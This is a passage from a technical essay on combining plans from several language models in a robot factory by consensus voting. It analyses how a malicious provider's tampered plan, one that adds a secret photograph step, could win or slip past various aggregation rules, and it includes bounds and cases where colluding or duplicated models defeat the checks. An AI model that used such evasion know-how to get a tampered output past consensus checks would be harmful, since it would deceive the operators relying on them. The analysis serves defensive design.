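Reputation ranges from 1 to 4, not from 0 to 4 as the authors say, because every plan gets a point for matching itself. A model that has never agreed with another on any step therefore keeps a quarter of the maximum reputation. Among models that mostly agree, reputations will differ by only a few per cent, so they will usually matter only when the consensus scores are close. But when the pool has shrunk to two plans, both have the same consensus score, so the plan from the model with the higher reputation is chosen, whatever it contains.

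More importantly, reputation measures how closely a model's past plans matched the other models' plans, not whether they were correct. Suppose three models keep putting Paint before ScanQR and a fourth keeps getting the order right. Each wrong plan scores 3.8 and the correct one scores 3.4. Because its correct plan differs from the others, the fourth model loses the vote on every such request and starts the next one with a lower reputation.

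An operator could base reputation on results instead, for example by having someone check the finished part. But the robots carry out only the winning plan, so the operator would learn little about the models that lost. To get a fair record for all the models, the operator would have to test them on requests with known answers.

A model's reputation could multiply either the score of its own plan or the similarities that plan contributes to the scores of the others. Keramat and colleagues' formula does the first, so a poor reputation makes it harder for a model's own plan to win, but that plan still counts in full towards the other scores. Minimum Bayes risk suggests the second. For pools of several models, Bertsch and colleagues allow each model a weight that determines how much its output counts as evidence about the rest. A plan's score is then the sum of its similarities to all the plans,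 each multiplied by the weight of the model that wrote the other plan.

In the example, giving D's model a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 1 would give scores of 2.8 for A and B, 2.6 for C and 2.33 for D. D, the tampered plan, drops to last place because it no longer gets a point for matching itself. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) weights evidence in this way when choosing among one model's answers to maths and coding problems. Its weights come from a separate model that rates each answer, so an answer can get more weight without any record of past agreement.

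### SenteTruth, where the weights compound

C-LLM, the system by Xian and colleagues that Keramat and colleagues adapted, also multiplies each answer's total similarity by a weight that reflects past agreement. Its algorithm, SenteTruth, leaves out an answer's similarity to itself and starts all nodes with the same weight. After choosing the answer with the highest product, it updates every node's weight:

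new weight = old weight × total similarity × (sum of all weights ÷ sum of all the products)

The part in brackets keeps the sum of the weights constant, so any weight that one node gains comes from the others.

Keramat and colleagues average past scores, while SenteTruth multiplies them, which makes a large difference over time. If the four-plan example were repeated ten times with the same results, D's reputation under the averaging rule would still be 92% of A's, as it was after the first request. Under SenteTruth, D's weight would fall to about 30% of A's. But C's weight would fall further, to about 22%, although C is honest and just omits the scan.

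Compounding makes more sense in C-LLM than it would in the factory. C-LLM's nodes are all supposed to query the same model, so a node that keeps differing in the same direction is probably not working as it should. Four models from four companies may differ consistently without any fault, for example because one writes longer plans.

Xian and colleagues found that the weights could compensate for a similarity measure that sometimes failed. In one run, four of the ten nodes secretly passed on answers from a different model. Those nodes' weights fell over successive rounds, so SenteTruth did not choose their answers even when they later scored higher on similarity than those from the honest nodes.

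The weights can also make a bad measure worse. The researchers tried them with TF-IDF, the word-counting measure, again with four nodes substituting another model. With ChatGPT and ChatGLM, adding the weights raised the share of unaltered answers selected from 82% to 100%. With ChatGPT and Llama, it cut the share from 30% to 0. The weights grow for whichever nodes the measure usually favours, so those nodes are selected more often, whether or not they are honest. A designer should therefore check that the measure picks out honest plans without weights before considering adding them.

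### Clustering before voting

The plan that painted the parts twice won because it lay between two groups. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025) studied this problem in text in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. In one example, a customer complains about a faulty router, and the prompt tells the model to reply with either steps to fix it or a draft email asking for a replacement, but not both. Of the six candidate replies, two give steps and three are emails. The sixth does a bit of each and is the only one that breaks the instructions, but the ordinary rule picks it because it is moderately similar to all the others.

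To find out how common this was, they built 3,000 sets of candidate replies that fell into known groups, such as lists and paragraphs, or questions and statements. With two standard similarity measures, the overall winner was also the most typical member of its own group in only 36% and 48% of cases.

One of their remedies is to cluster the candidates first. A consensus module could then choose the largest cluster and return its medoid. Another remedy is to count any similarity below some threshold as 0, so that a plan gets no credit for vaguely resembling all the others. In the painting example, a threshold of 0.7 would leave a three-way tie, which at least shows that the models did not agree on how to do the job.

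The threshold is hard to set for plans. It has to be above 0.83 to separate D from A and B in the four-plan example. But adding one photograph to a 20-step plan gives a similarity of 0.95, so a threshold just above 0.83 would put the tampered plan in the honest group. The threshold would have to depend on plan length, or the module could group only plans that are identical after harmless reordering.

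*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) clusters answers by meaning, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same answer, and takes the largest cluster. It then asks a language model to pick the best answer in that cluster, judging correctness, completeness, reasoning and fit to the task. This could work well for honest plans but is riskier with tampered ones, since D's plan would probably fall in the same cluster as A's, and a model judging completeness might even prefer the version with the photograph.

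Clustering is most useful when the pool is large and there are several good ways to carry out a request. With four models, the plans are quite likely to split into two groups of two, and clustering doesn't show which group is better.

### Ignoring the plans that are furthest away

The row sum uses every similarity, including those to plans that are badly wrong. Some rules leave out the most distant plans. Hsu and Sabato (2013), in *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails*, analyse a rule that finds the smallest distance from each candidate that covers more than half of the pool, counting the candidate itself, and selects the candidate for which this distance is smallest. With four plans, this is the distance to the second-nearest other plan.

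Their analysis shows when the smallest-median-distance rule beats the medoid. If more than half of the candidates lie within some distance ε of the correct answer, the rule always picks a candidate within 3ε of it. (*GROS* (2024) proves the same bound for combining statistical estimates.) The medoid's bound depends on the share of candidates within ε. It is 4ε when that share is three quarters, and it grows without limit as the share approaches a half. Both results require the triangle inequality, which the LCS distance satisfies.

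In a pool of four, neither bound is tight enough to exclude a plan with a small addition. If the three honest plans lie within 0.1 of the correct one, the bounds are 0.3 and 0.4, but D's photograph puts it only 0.17 from the correct plan. The median-distance rule does worse than the row sum in the four-plan example. A, B and D each have two other plans within 0.17, so they tie, and Hsu and Sabato's rule can select any of them.

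Krum is a similar rule that Blanchard and colleagues designed for training a machine-learning model across many computers. Each computer proposes an adjustment to the model as a list of numbers, and a central server has to pick a trustworthy proposal. If up to f of the n computers may be malicious, Krum scores each proposal by adding up its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then picks the proposal with the lowest score.

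They rejected the simpler rule of picking the proposal closest to all the others because two malicious participants can defeat it. One proposes something so extreme that it drags the average far from the honest proposals, and the other proposes that average. This trick is weaker with plans, since no two plans can be more than 1 apart. They also say the simpler rule tolerates one malicious participant, the most that Keramat and colleagues allow for in a pool of four.

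Krum's guarantee doesn't cover a pool of four models with one attacker, because it requires n > 2f + 2 and both sides equal 4 here. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) states the condition as n ≥ 2f + 3, so a pool with one attacker needs at least five models.

With four plans, each score is based on just one neighbour, so the two plans closest to each other always tie for first place, as A and B do in the example. If the three honest plans all differed, and the attacker copied one of them and added a photograph, the copy and the original might well be the closest pair. The tie-break would then decide whether the user got the tampered plan.

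*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a version of Krum that discards the f most distant proposals instead of f + 1. With four participants, one of them an attacker, the squared distance from the chosen proposal to the average of the honest proposals is at most nine times the honest proposals' own average squared distance from that average. The proof is for lists of numbers and doesn't carry over directly to plans, which have no average.

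The rules give these results on the four-plan example:

| Rule | A and B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row sum (highest wins) | 3.63 | 3.27 | 3.33 | A or B |
| Exact match (highest wins) | 2 | 1 | 1 | A or B |
| Smallest median distance (lowest wins) | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 | A, B or D |
| Original Krum (lowest wins) | 0 | 0.040 | 0.028 | A or B |
| Later version of Krum (lowest wins) | 0.028 | 0.080 | 0.056 | A or B |

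In larger pools, leaving out distant plans can be an advantage. Suppose two of seven providers are malicious. The five honest plans have a similarity of 0.7 to one another, and the two malicious providers submit identical plans with a similarity of 0.65 to each honest one. The row sum picks a tampered plan, by 5.25 to 5.1, because the two tampered plans have a similarity of 1 to each other. The median-distance rule picks an honest plan, since an honest plan has more than half of the pool within a distance of 0.30, while a tampered one needs 0.35. Krum's condition holds here, but Krum still picks a tampered plan, which has the lower score (0.245, against 0.27 for an honest plan). Krum's guarantee limits how far the winner can be from the honest proposals, and a tampered plan can be within that limit.

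The row sum seems a reasonable default for four models with at most one attacker. With seven or more models, a few bad plans might support one another, so the median-distance rule is worth considering. Krum suits pools of at least five in which some outputs could be very far from the rest, which is more likely with lists of numbers than with plans.

### Building a new plan instead

All of these rules return a plan that some model wrote. The generalized median is the object with the smallest total distance to the candidates, whether or not it is one of them. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) gives an example with four rankings of the numbers 1 to 5, each of which swaps a different pair of neighbours in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The median is that original order, which is not among the four rankings.

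This could help if four models each made a different small mistake in the same plan. But no model would have considered the new plan as a whole, so a factory that built plans this way would need to check that each one worked.

### Learning when to trust the majority

The rules so far use the same arithmetic for every request. A learned aggregator is a separate model, trained on past cases, that uses the pattern of agreement among the outputs to estimate which one is most likely to be correct.

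Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, built an aggregator for three small open models from different developers. For each answer, the aggregator received its average, highest and lowest similarity to the other answers, the size of its cluster, a rating of its reasoning, the model's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on past questions. The best version was a graph neural network, which treats the answers as points and links those that are similar. It got 60.3% of questions right across maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, compared with 55.6% for the best single model on each test and 52.2% for a majority vote.

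The majority vote did worse than the best single model, presumably because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. The aggregator could learn when to choose the minority's plan, but agreement was still its most useful information. In a simpler version of the aggregator, removing the similarity and cluster features lowered the score by 5.1 points, more than removing any other group. Those features alone gave 56.2%, barely above the best single model, so combining agreement with other evidence produced much of the gain.

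Kallem's aggregator was trained on about 3,200 questions with known answers, while Keramat and colleagues' benchmark has only 30 requests. The aggregator also needs retraining whenever a model in the pool changes. An aggregator trained only on unintentional errors would have no examples of tampering, and might rely on a malicious provider because its model had been accurate in the past.

Jinnai and colleagues' method requires less data. It adds a quality score to each answer's average similarity, and a single setting controls how much the similarity counts. At one extreme the method picks the answer with the best quality score, and at the other it picks the medoid. In the factory, the quality score could come from a program that checks whether a plan would work and deducts points for steps the request doesn't call for. If the program deducted enough for the photograph, D would rank below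 C.

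## Why agreement should expose a wrong or tampered plan

The consensus module returns the plan nearest the middle of the pool. Two separate arguments suggest that this plan will be good. The first, which covers honest mistakes, is that models which err independently will make different mistakes, while correct plans will coincide. The second, which covers tampering, is that untampered plans lie close together, so the module cannot select a plan far from them, however cleverly the attacker chose it.

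### More ways to be wrong than right

Keramat and colleagues assume that each request has exactly one correct plan. Suppose it is Grasp, ScanQR, Paint, Navigate, Deposit. Leaving out one step gives 5 wrong plans, swapping two neighbouring steps gives 4, and adding one of the factory's nine skills somewhere gives 49, so 58 wrong plans differ from the correct one by a single error.

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time, err independently and are equally likely to make any of these slips. They both return the correct plan on 81% of requests and the same wrong plan on 0.02%. If their plans match, the odds that they are correct are about 4,700 to 1. Real models are much more likely to leave out the scan than to add a Cut before the Deposit, so the true odds would be lower.

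Partial similarity can select a correct plan that only one model wrote, if the other models make different mistakes. If one model returns the correct plan and three others each leave out a different step, the correct plan has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the others, and they have a similarity of 0.75 to one another. The correct plan wins by 3.40 to 3.30. But if two of the three leave out the same step, their plan wins by 3.55 to 3.40.

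Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019), in *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, studied this effect among crowdsourcing workers. They call it the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line about happy families, because good workers are alike and each bad worker is bad in a different way. When answers are lists of numbers and the distance between them is the squared difference, a worker's expected average distance from the others is:

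worker's error + crowd's average error − 2 × overlap between the worker's bias and the crowd's

"Error" means expected distance from the truth, and "bias" means the direction in which someone tends to miss. If the crowd has no overall bias, the last term is zero, and the workers closest to the rest are the most accurate. A worker who shares the crowd's bias looks more accurate than they are. Without any assumption about bias, Meir and colleagues can guarantee only that a worker with more than nine times the average error will, in expectation, look worse than one with below-average error.

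The formula is for lists of numbers, so it doesn't carry over exactly to plans. But it suggests that the reputation score, which averages past agreement, would reflect accuracy only if the models shared few biases.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic result about independent judgments dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet studied majority votes between two options, such as convicting and acquitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his assumptions in modern form. Every voter has the same probability p of being right, p is greater than one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only) and approaches 1. If p is 0.8, a majority of three voters is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five is right 94.2% of the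 time. If p is 0.4, larger groups do worse, falling from 35.2% with three voters to 31.7% with five.

A correct plan can win without a majority because wrong plans can differ from one another, whereas with only two options everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. In *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) separate the most tempting wrong answer from the scattered ones. Suppose each voter has a 28% chance of giving the correct answer, a 12% chance of giving the tempting wrong one, and a 60% chance of giving some other wrong answer, none of them common. A large enough group of independent voters will almost always choose correctly, although most of its members are wrong. If the 28% and 12% were swapped, the group would almost always choose wrongly. The scattered answers affect only how many voters are needed.

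Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The four models in the factory never see one another's plans, so they don't influence one another. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters who never communicate can still be right or wrong together because they share evidence or a way of thinking. All four models read the same request, rules and worked examples, so a misleading example could lead them all into the same mistake.

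One could instead assume that the models err independently on requests of the same kind, but most models will probably be wrong on some kinds. Suppose each model is right 95% of the time on nine tenths of requests and 20% of the time on the remaining tenth, which are misleading in some way. A single model is then right on 87.5% of all requests. As the factory adds models, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on the ordinary requests and wrong on the misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 90%.

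### Liu's law

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, derives formulas for a pool in which each model answers once and the most common answer wins. They have three inputs besides the number of models:

- a is the models' average accuracy.
- ρ is the error correlation, averaged over pairs of models. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always wrong together.
- s is the probability that a wrong model gives the particular wrong answer that other wrong models also tend to give.

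Liu assumes that every request has a hidden difficulty, which sets the chance that each model gets it right, perhaps 99% on one request and 40% on another. Across requests, this chance follows a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, with average a and a spread that depends on ρ. On any one request, the models err independently. A model that errs gives the shared wrong answer with probability s and otherwise makes a mistake of its own.

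With M models and k = 1/ρ − 1, the chance that all of them give the same wrong answer is:

sᴹ × the product of [(1 − a)k + j] / [k + j] for j = 0, 1, …, M − 1

The product is the chance that all M models are wrong, or the co-failure rate β. Multiplying β by sᴹ gives the chance that they are also wrong in the same way.

For four models with a = 0.9, ρ = 0.3 and s = 0.5, k is 2.33, (1 − a)k is 0.233, and the four factors in the product are 0.100, 0.370, 0.515 and 0.606. The first factor is the chance that one model is wrong, and each later factor is the chance that another is wrong given that all the earlier ones are. If three models have failed, the request is probably hard, so the fourth fails 61% of the time. The product is 0.0116, so all four models are wrong on about 1.2% of requests. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.1⁴, or 0.01%.

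Since s⁴ is 1/16, the four models agree on a wrong plan on about 0.07% of requests. An error correlation of 0.3 may be optimistic, because the correlation averaged 0.47 among Liu's models from different developers. At 0.47, all four models would err on 2.7% of requests.

A wrong plan can also win without being unanimous. Liu's formula puts the vote's accuracy at 97.3% for the worked example, compared with 90% for a single model and 99.8% for four independent models. But the formula counts every tie as a correct result. On 1.6% of requests, two models are right and the other two make the same mistake. On another 1.5%, all four plans differ and one is correct. If the module broke these ties at random, the accuracy would fall to 95.4%.

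Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a user cannot tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one. In their worked example, about one unanimous result in 1,050 would be wrong, compared with one in 105,000 if errors were independent. Disagreement is also weaker evidence of trouble than it may appear. By Sasahara and colleagues' formula for questions with two possible answers, four independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will disagree on 34% of questions.

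### Liu's experiments

Liu tested agreement between models on seven sets of questions. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems. MATH-500, OlympiadBench and the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers contain harder, competition-style ones. GPQA covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects.

For each question, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the question once without seeing the candidates. For each candidate, Liu's program counted how many of these three models had reached the same answer. It picked the candidate with the highest count, breaking ties by how often the answer appeared among the 12. Liu compared this with self-consistency, which takes the most common of the 12 answers, and with having Qwen score its own solutions from 0 to 10. The table gives the percentage of questions that each method and an ideal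 selector would get right.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen's own scores | Self-consistency | Agreement with other models | Ideal selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 95.9 | 96.7 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 93.2 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 62.2 | 65.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 30.0 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
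| GPQA | 198 | 26.3 | 33.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.9 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

Agreement with other models scored higher than self-consistency on all seven problem sets. The most convincing gain is the 7.2 points on OlympiadBench, because that set has 674 problems. The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to six problems, and the gain on GPQA could be chance. When DeepSeek wrote the candidates instead, agreement still scored higher on five sets and tied on GSM8K and AIME 2025.

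Liu also tried the method on programming tasks, counting two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on the same inputs, which is closer to comparing plans by their results. The consensus program passed the tests on 90.9% of tasks, while the four models individually ranged from 81.1% to 93.3%. Agreement did slightly worse than the best model, but a user would need test results to know which model was best.

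To test the law, Liu had the four models answer every question directly and took the most common answer. Liu measured the law's inputs on each set and used them to predict how often the vote would be right and how often all four models would give the same wrong answer. Liu calls the second figure the shared-error floor, because no measure of agreement can detect those errors. All figures below are percentages.

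| Benchmark | Vote correct: measured | Predicted | Same wrong answer: measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3 | 97.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| MATH-500 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4 | 75.9 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 75.6 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3 | 53.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| GPQA | 36.9 | 38.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8 | 46.1 | 14.3 | 15.5 |

The predictions were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for accuracy and 0.9 points for the floor. Liu got this close only by replacing the single number s with a list of how often wrong models gave each of the most common wrong answers. With s alone, the average errors were 5.5 and 4.6 points. Most of that error in the floor came from MMLU-Pro, where the formula using s alone predicted that all four models would share a wrong answer on 41% of questions. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, so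 wrong answers often coincide, but on more than one option.

Liu says the floor is near zero in maths and higher in science, where models share misconceptions. The numbers fit this only loosely, since the floor is higher on OlympiadBench than on GPQA. An appendix also reports no shared errors on 530 maths problems, which conflicts with the 0.4% on MATH-500.

The four models were unanimously "wrong" on six GPQA questions, which Liu examined individually. Two of the answers were correct, but the grader had rejected them because of their format. On the other four questions, the models had followed the same convention or shortcut. For example, they all gave an energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram. Similarly, four models planning factory work might all schedule painting before inspection because that is the usual order.

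The grading problem may extend beyond those two questions, because 37% is surprisingly low for these models on GPQA, where questions normally have four options and guessing would score 25%. A grader that rejects correct answers would also make the error correlation look higher than it is, since it might mark several models wrong for the same correct answer.

A factory could use Liu's law to estimate how much a pool of models would help, but it would first need to measure the law's inputs on requests with known correct plans. Liu suggests using a few hundred such requests, but Keramat and colleagues' benchmark has 30. The law also assumes an exact-match vote, so it would not directly predict the accuracy of a module that gives credit for partial similarity.

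### Why a distant plan can't win

The formulas above apply only to random errors, so they don't cover a plan written by an attacker. The argument that agreement should expose a tampered plan instead uses the distances between plans, where distance is 1 minus similarity.

Suppose h honest plans all lie within a distance δ of one another. There are b other plans, which can be anything at all, including plans by attackers who have seen the honest ones and are working together. If h is greater than b, the medoid lies within this distance of every honest plan:

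2(h − 1)δ / (h − b)

The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two plans is never more than the sum of their distances to any third plan. Let m be the medoid, x any honest plan, and D the distance between them.

1. Because m is the medoid, its total distance to all the plans is no larger than x's.
2. The total for x is at most (h − 1)δ plus its distances to the b other plans.
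3. The honest plans besides x are within δ of x, so each is at least D − δ from m. Adding the distance D from m to x, the honest plans contribute at least hD − (h − 1)δ to m's total.
4. Each of the b other plans is at most D closer to m than it is to x. Together they contribute at least x's distances to them, minus bD.
5. The distances from x to the other plans appear on both sides and cancel. This leaves hD − (h − 1)δ − bD ≤ (h − 1)δ, which rearranges to the bound.

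For three honest plans and one malicious one, the bound is 2 × 2δ / 2 = 2δ, and with a single attacker it stays 2δ for any number of honest plans. A single attacker must also meet a stricter condition to win, because its plan must be, on average, at least as close to the honest plans as they are to one another. This follows from adding up the comparisons with each honest plan, since the winning plan's total distance is no larger than any of theirs.

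Similar bounds hold for related rules. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* proves a bound of the same form for the generalized median, which need not be one of the submitted plans. For lists of numbers, *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013) shows that if three quarters of the points lie within r of some target, the geometric median lies within 3r of it. With ordinary straight-line distance, this improves to 1.06r. *RoPoLL* (2026) applies the straight-line version to panels of language models that judge other models' work, and notes in its proof that no fixed bound is possible once a majority of the points are corrupt.

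### Which distances the proof covers

The bound holds only for distances that obey the triangle inequality. In *LCS Graph Kernel Based on Wasserstein Distance*, Huang, Fang and Kasai (2020) prove this inequality for the distance that Keramat and colleagues' formula implies, 1 − |LCS| / (length of the longer plan).

The main step in the proof shows that if plans X and Z are each close to a third plan Y, they can't be too far from each other. The steps Y shares with X and the steps it shares with Z all come from Y, so if Y has five steps and shares four with each plan, at least three must be common to all three plans. Those three steps appear in the same order in X and Z. The proof excludes empty plans, so the module should reject them before it compares the rest.

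*The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric* (2022) notes that edit distance doesn't have this property when divided by the length of the longer plan. For example, the plans "Join, Paint" and "Paint, Join" are two edits apart, so the distance between them is 2/2, or 1. But each is only one edit from "Paint, Join, Paint", a distance of 1/3, and those two distances add up to only 2/3. A module that used this version of edit distance would lose the guarantee.

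### What the bound leaves open

If the honest plans are identical, δ is 0 and the winner must be identical to them. The protection weakens as the honest plans differ more. The bound is 0.4 if they differ by up to 0.2, and 1 if they differ by up to 0.5. A bound of 1 rules out nothing, because no two plans can be further apart than that. The two correct plans that did separate jobs in different orders were 0.5 apart.

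The bound limits a plan's distance from the honest plans but not the harm it can do, so a plan within the bound can still include a secret photograph. The bound also holds when the honest plans are wrong. If three honest models all leave out the scan, their plans form a tight majority, and the bound keeps the winner close to those flawed plans.

The term "breakdown point" can be misleading here. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* defines it as the share of corrupted items that can push the result infinitely far away. A distance with a maximum value, such as the LCS distance, has no breakdown point, so the median is always robust by that definition. But a plan at the maximum distance of 1 shares no steps with the honest plan, which is the worst result for the user.

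### One third or one half

The one-third limit that Keramat and colleagues borrowed from Pease, Shostak and Lamport applies to computers that reach agreement by exchanging messages. An example with three computers shows why the limit exists. Computer 1 is supposed to send the same instruction to computers 2 and 3, which then tell each other what they received. Computer 3 receives "paint" from computer 1, but computer 2 reports that it received "cut". Either computer 1 sent two different instructions or computer 2 passed on a false report, and computer 3 cannot tell which. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that further messages don't help, and that agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of the computers are faulty. They also showed that the limit disappears if faulty computers cannot misreport what others sent, which unforgeable signatures can ensure.

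The factory avoids this problem because every plan goes to a single module. If the module is trustworthy and the honest plans are identical, the bound is only h > b, a simple majority. Two honest models would then outvote one attacker. An even split is not enough, because two identical malicious plans would tie with two honest ones.

The one-third limit would matter again if several organisations that didn't trust one another each ran their own copy of the module. A malicious provider could send a different plan to each copy, so the copies would have to agree on which plans to compare. If providers first signed their plans and published them on the ledger, that would avoid most of this problem.

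A bare majority gives little protection when the honest plans differ. With four honest providers out of seven, the bound is 6δ, compared with 2.67δ for five. If fewer than a third of the providers are malicious, the bound stays below 4δ. The one-third rule is therefore a reasonable safety margin, even though its proof concerns a different problem.

Honest mistakes can eliminate that margin. If one of the three honest models returns a plan far from the correct one, only two of the four plans are good, and the bound no longer applies. With the accuracy and error correlation from the worked example, at least one of the three honest models errs on 21% of requests. Many of those mistakes will be small enough to leave the plan near the correct one, but a factory that expects both errors and attacks has good reason to use more than four models.

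## Choosing models that do not make the same mistakes

Extra models protect the factory only if they make different mistakes from its existing models. Models from different companies fail on many of the same questions, often with the same wrong answer, so buying from several companies may not be enough. An operator should measure how much the models' errors overlap before relying on their agreement.

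### How often two models are wrong together

Suppose the operator has a set of requests with known correct plans and marks each model's plan as right or wrong. Let p1 and p2 be two models' error rates and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of requests on which both are wrong is:

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from error correlation. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and ρ is 0.3, the terms are 0.01 and 0.027. Both models are then wrong on 3.7% of requests, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 37% of the time.

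*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls this the false-agreement rate and applies it to true-or-false claims, where two models that are both wrong about a claim always agree. Two wrong plans can differ, so 3.7% is an upper limit on shared errors in the factory.

A more diverse pair can be worse. Suppose the operator replaces the second model with one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's (ρ = 0.2) but that is wrong 20% of the time. The terms become 0.02 and 0.024, so the pair is wrong together on 4.4% of requests.

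Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing model families was similarly disappointing. They tested 15 open models from five families on claims from five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. For this comparison, they trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of using its written answers. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

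This is partly because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and partly because some models that appeared only in mixed pairs were less accurate. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a pair is much more informative than knowing who made the models.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Two models that accept both claims must share an error. A factory could ask each model whether a part must be scanned before it is painted and, separately, whether it must be painted before it is scanned. The method misses models that are consistently wrong. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, it caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in the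 models' own answers, depending on the dataset.

### The same wrong answer from different companies

In the largest study of this kind, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

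Pairs of models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than other pairs did. But so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

Models can also be confident in the errors they share. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them (67%). Ding estimated that they would match on 31% by chance, given the models' tendency to favour certain answer letters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4.1 on 10 of their 14 joint errors (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12 (50%),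 which could be a coincidence.

For these shared errors, each model gave the same wrong answer in most of its repeated attempts, so asking it again would not have revealed the problem. The sample is small, though, and Ding suspects that a few of the questions have wrong answer keys. A wrong key would make several correct models appear to share a mistake.

### Two products, one model

In Kim and colleagues' data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, differing on only about four of roughly 3,100. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two products. The match doesn't prove that they are the same model, but it is safer to treat them as one when choosing a pool until the suppliers explain it.

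Counting one model twice can change which plan wins. Suppose three different models return these plans:

- Model A: Grasp, ScanQR, Paint, Navigate, Deposit (correct)
- Model B: the same plan with an unnecessary Measure after ScanQR
- Model C: Grasp, Paint, ScanQR, Navigate, Deposit (paints over the code)

A's plan wins with a consensus score of 2.63, and C's comes last with 2.47. If the factory adds a fourth product that is really model C under another name, C's plan gets an extra point from its duplicate and wins by 3.47 to 3.43.

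Duplicates also weaken the protection against tampering. Anyone who altered the underlying model would control two of the four plans, but the designers assumed an attacker would control fewer than a third.

The operator should ask each supplier which base model its product uses, then compare each pair of products on requests that both get wrong. The operator learns little from correct answers, because any two accurate models will match on most of them. The comparison is worth repeating occasionally, since a supplier can change the model without changing the product's name.

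### What happened when programmers worked separately

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. The method's expected reliability depended on the assumption that teams working separately would make unrelated mistakes.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

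Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If the programs had the same failure rates but independent errors, that would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the common faults the researchers had analysed all involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points in a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

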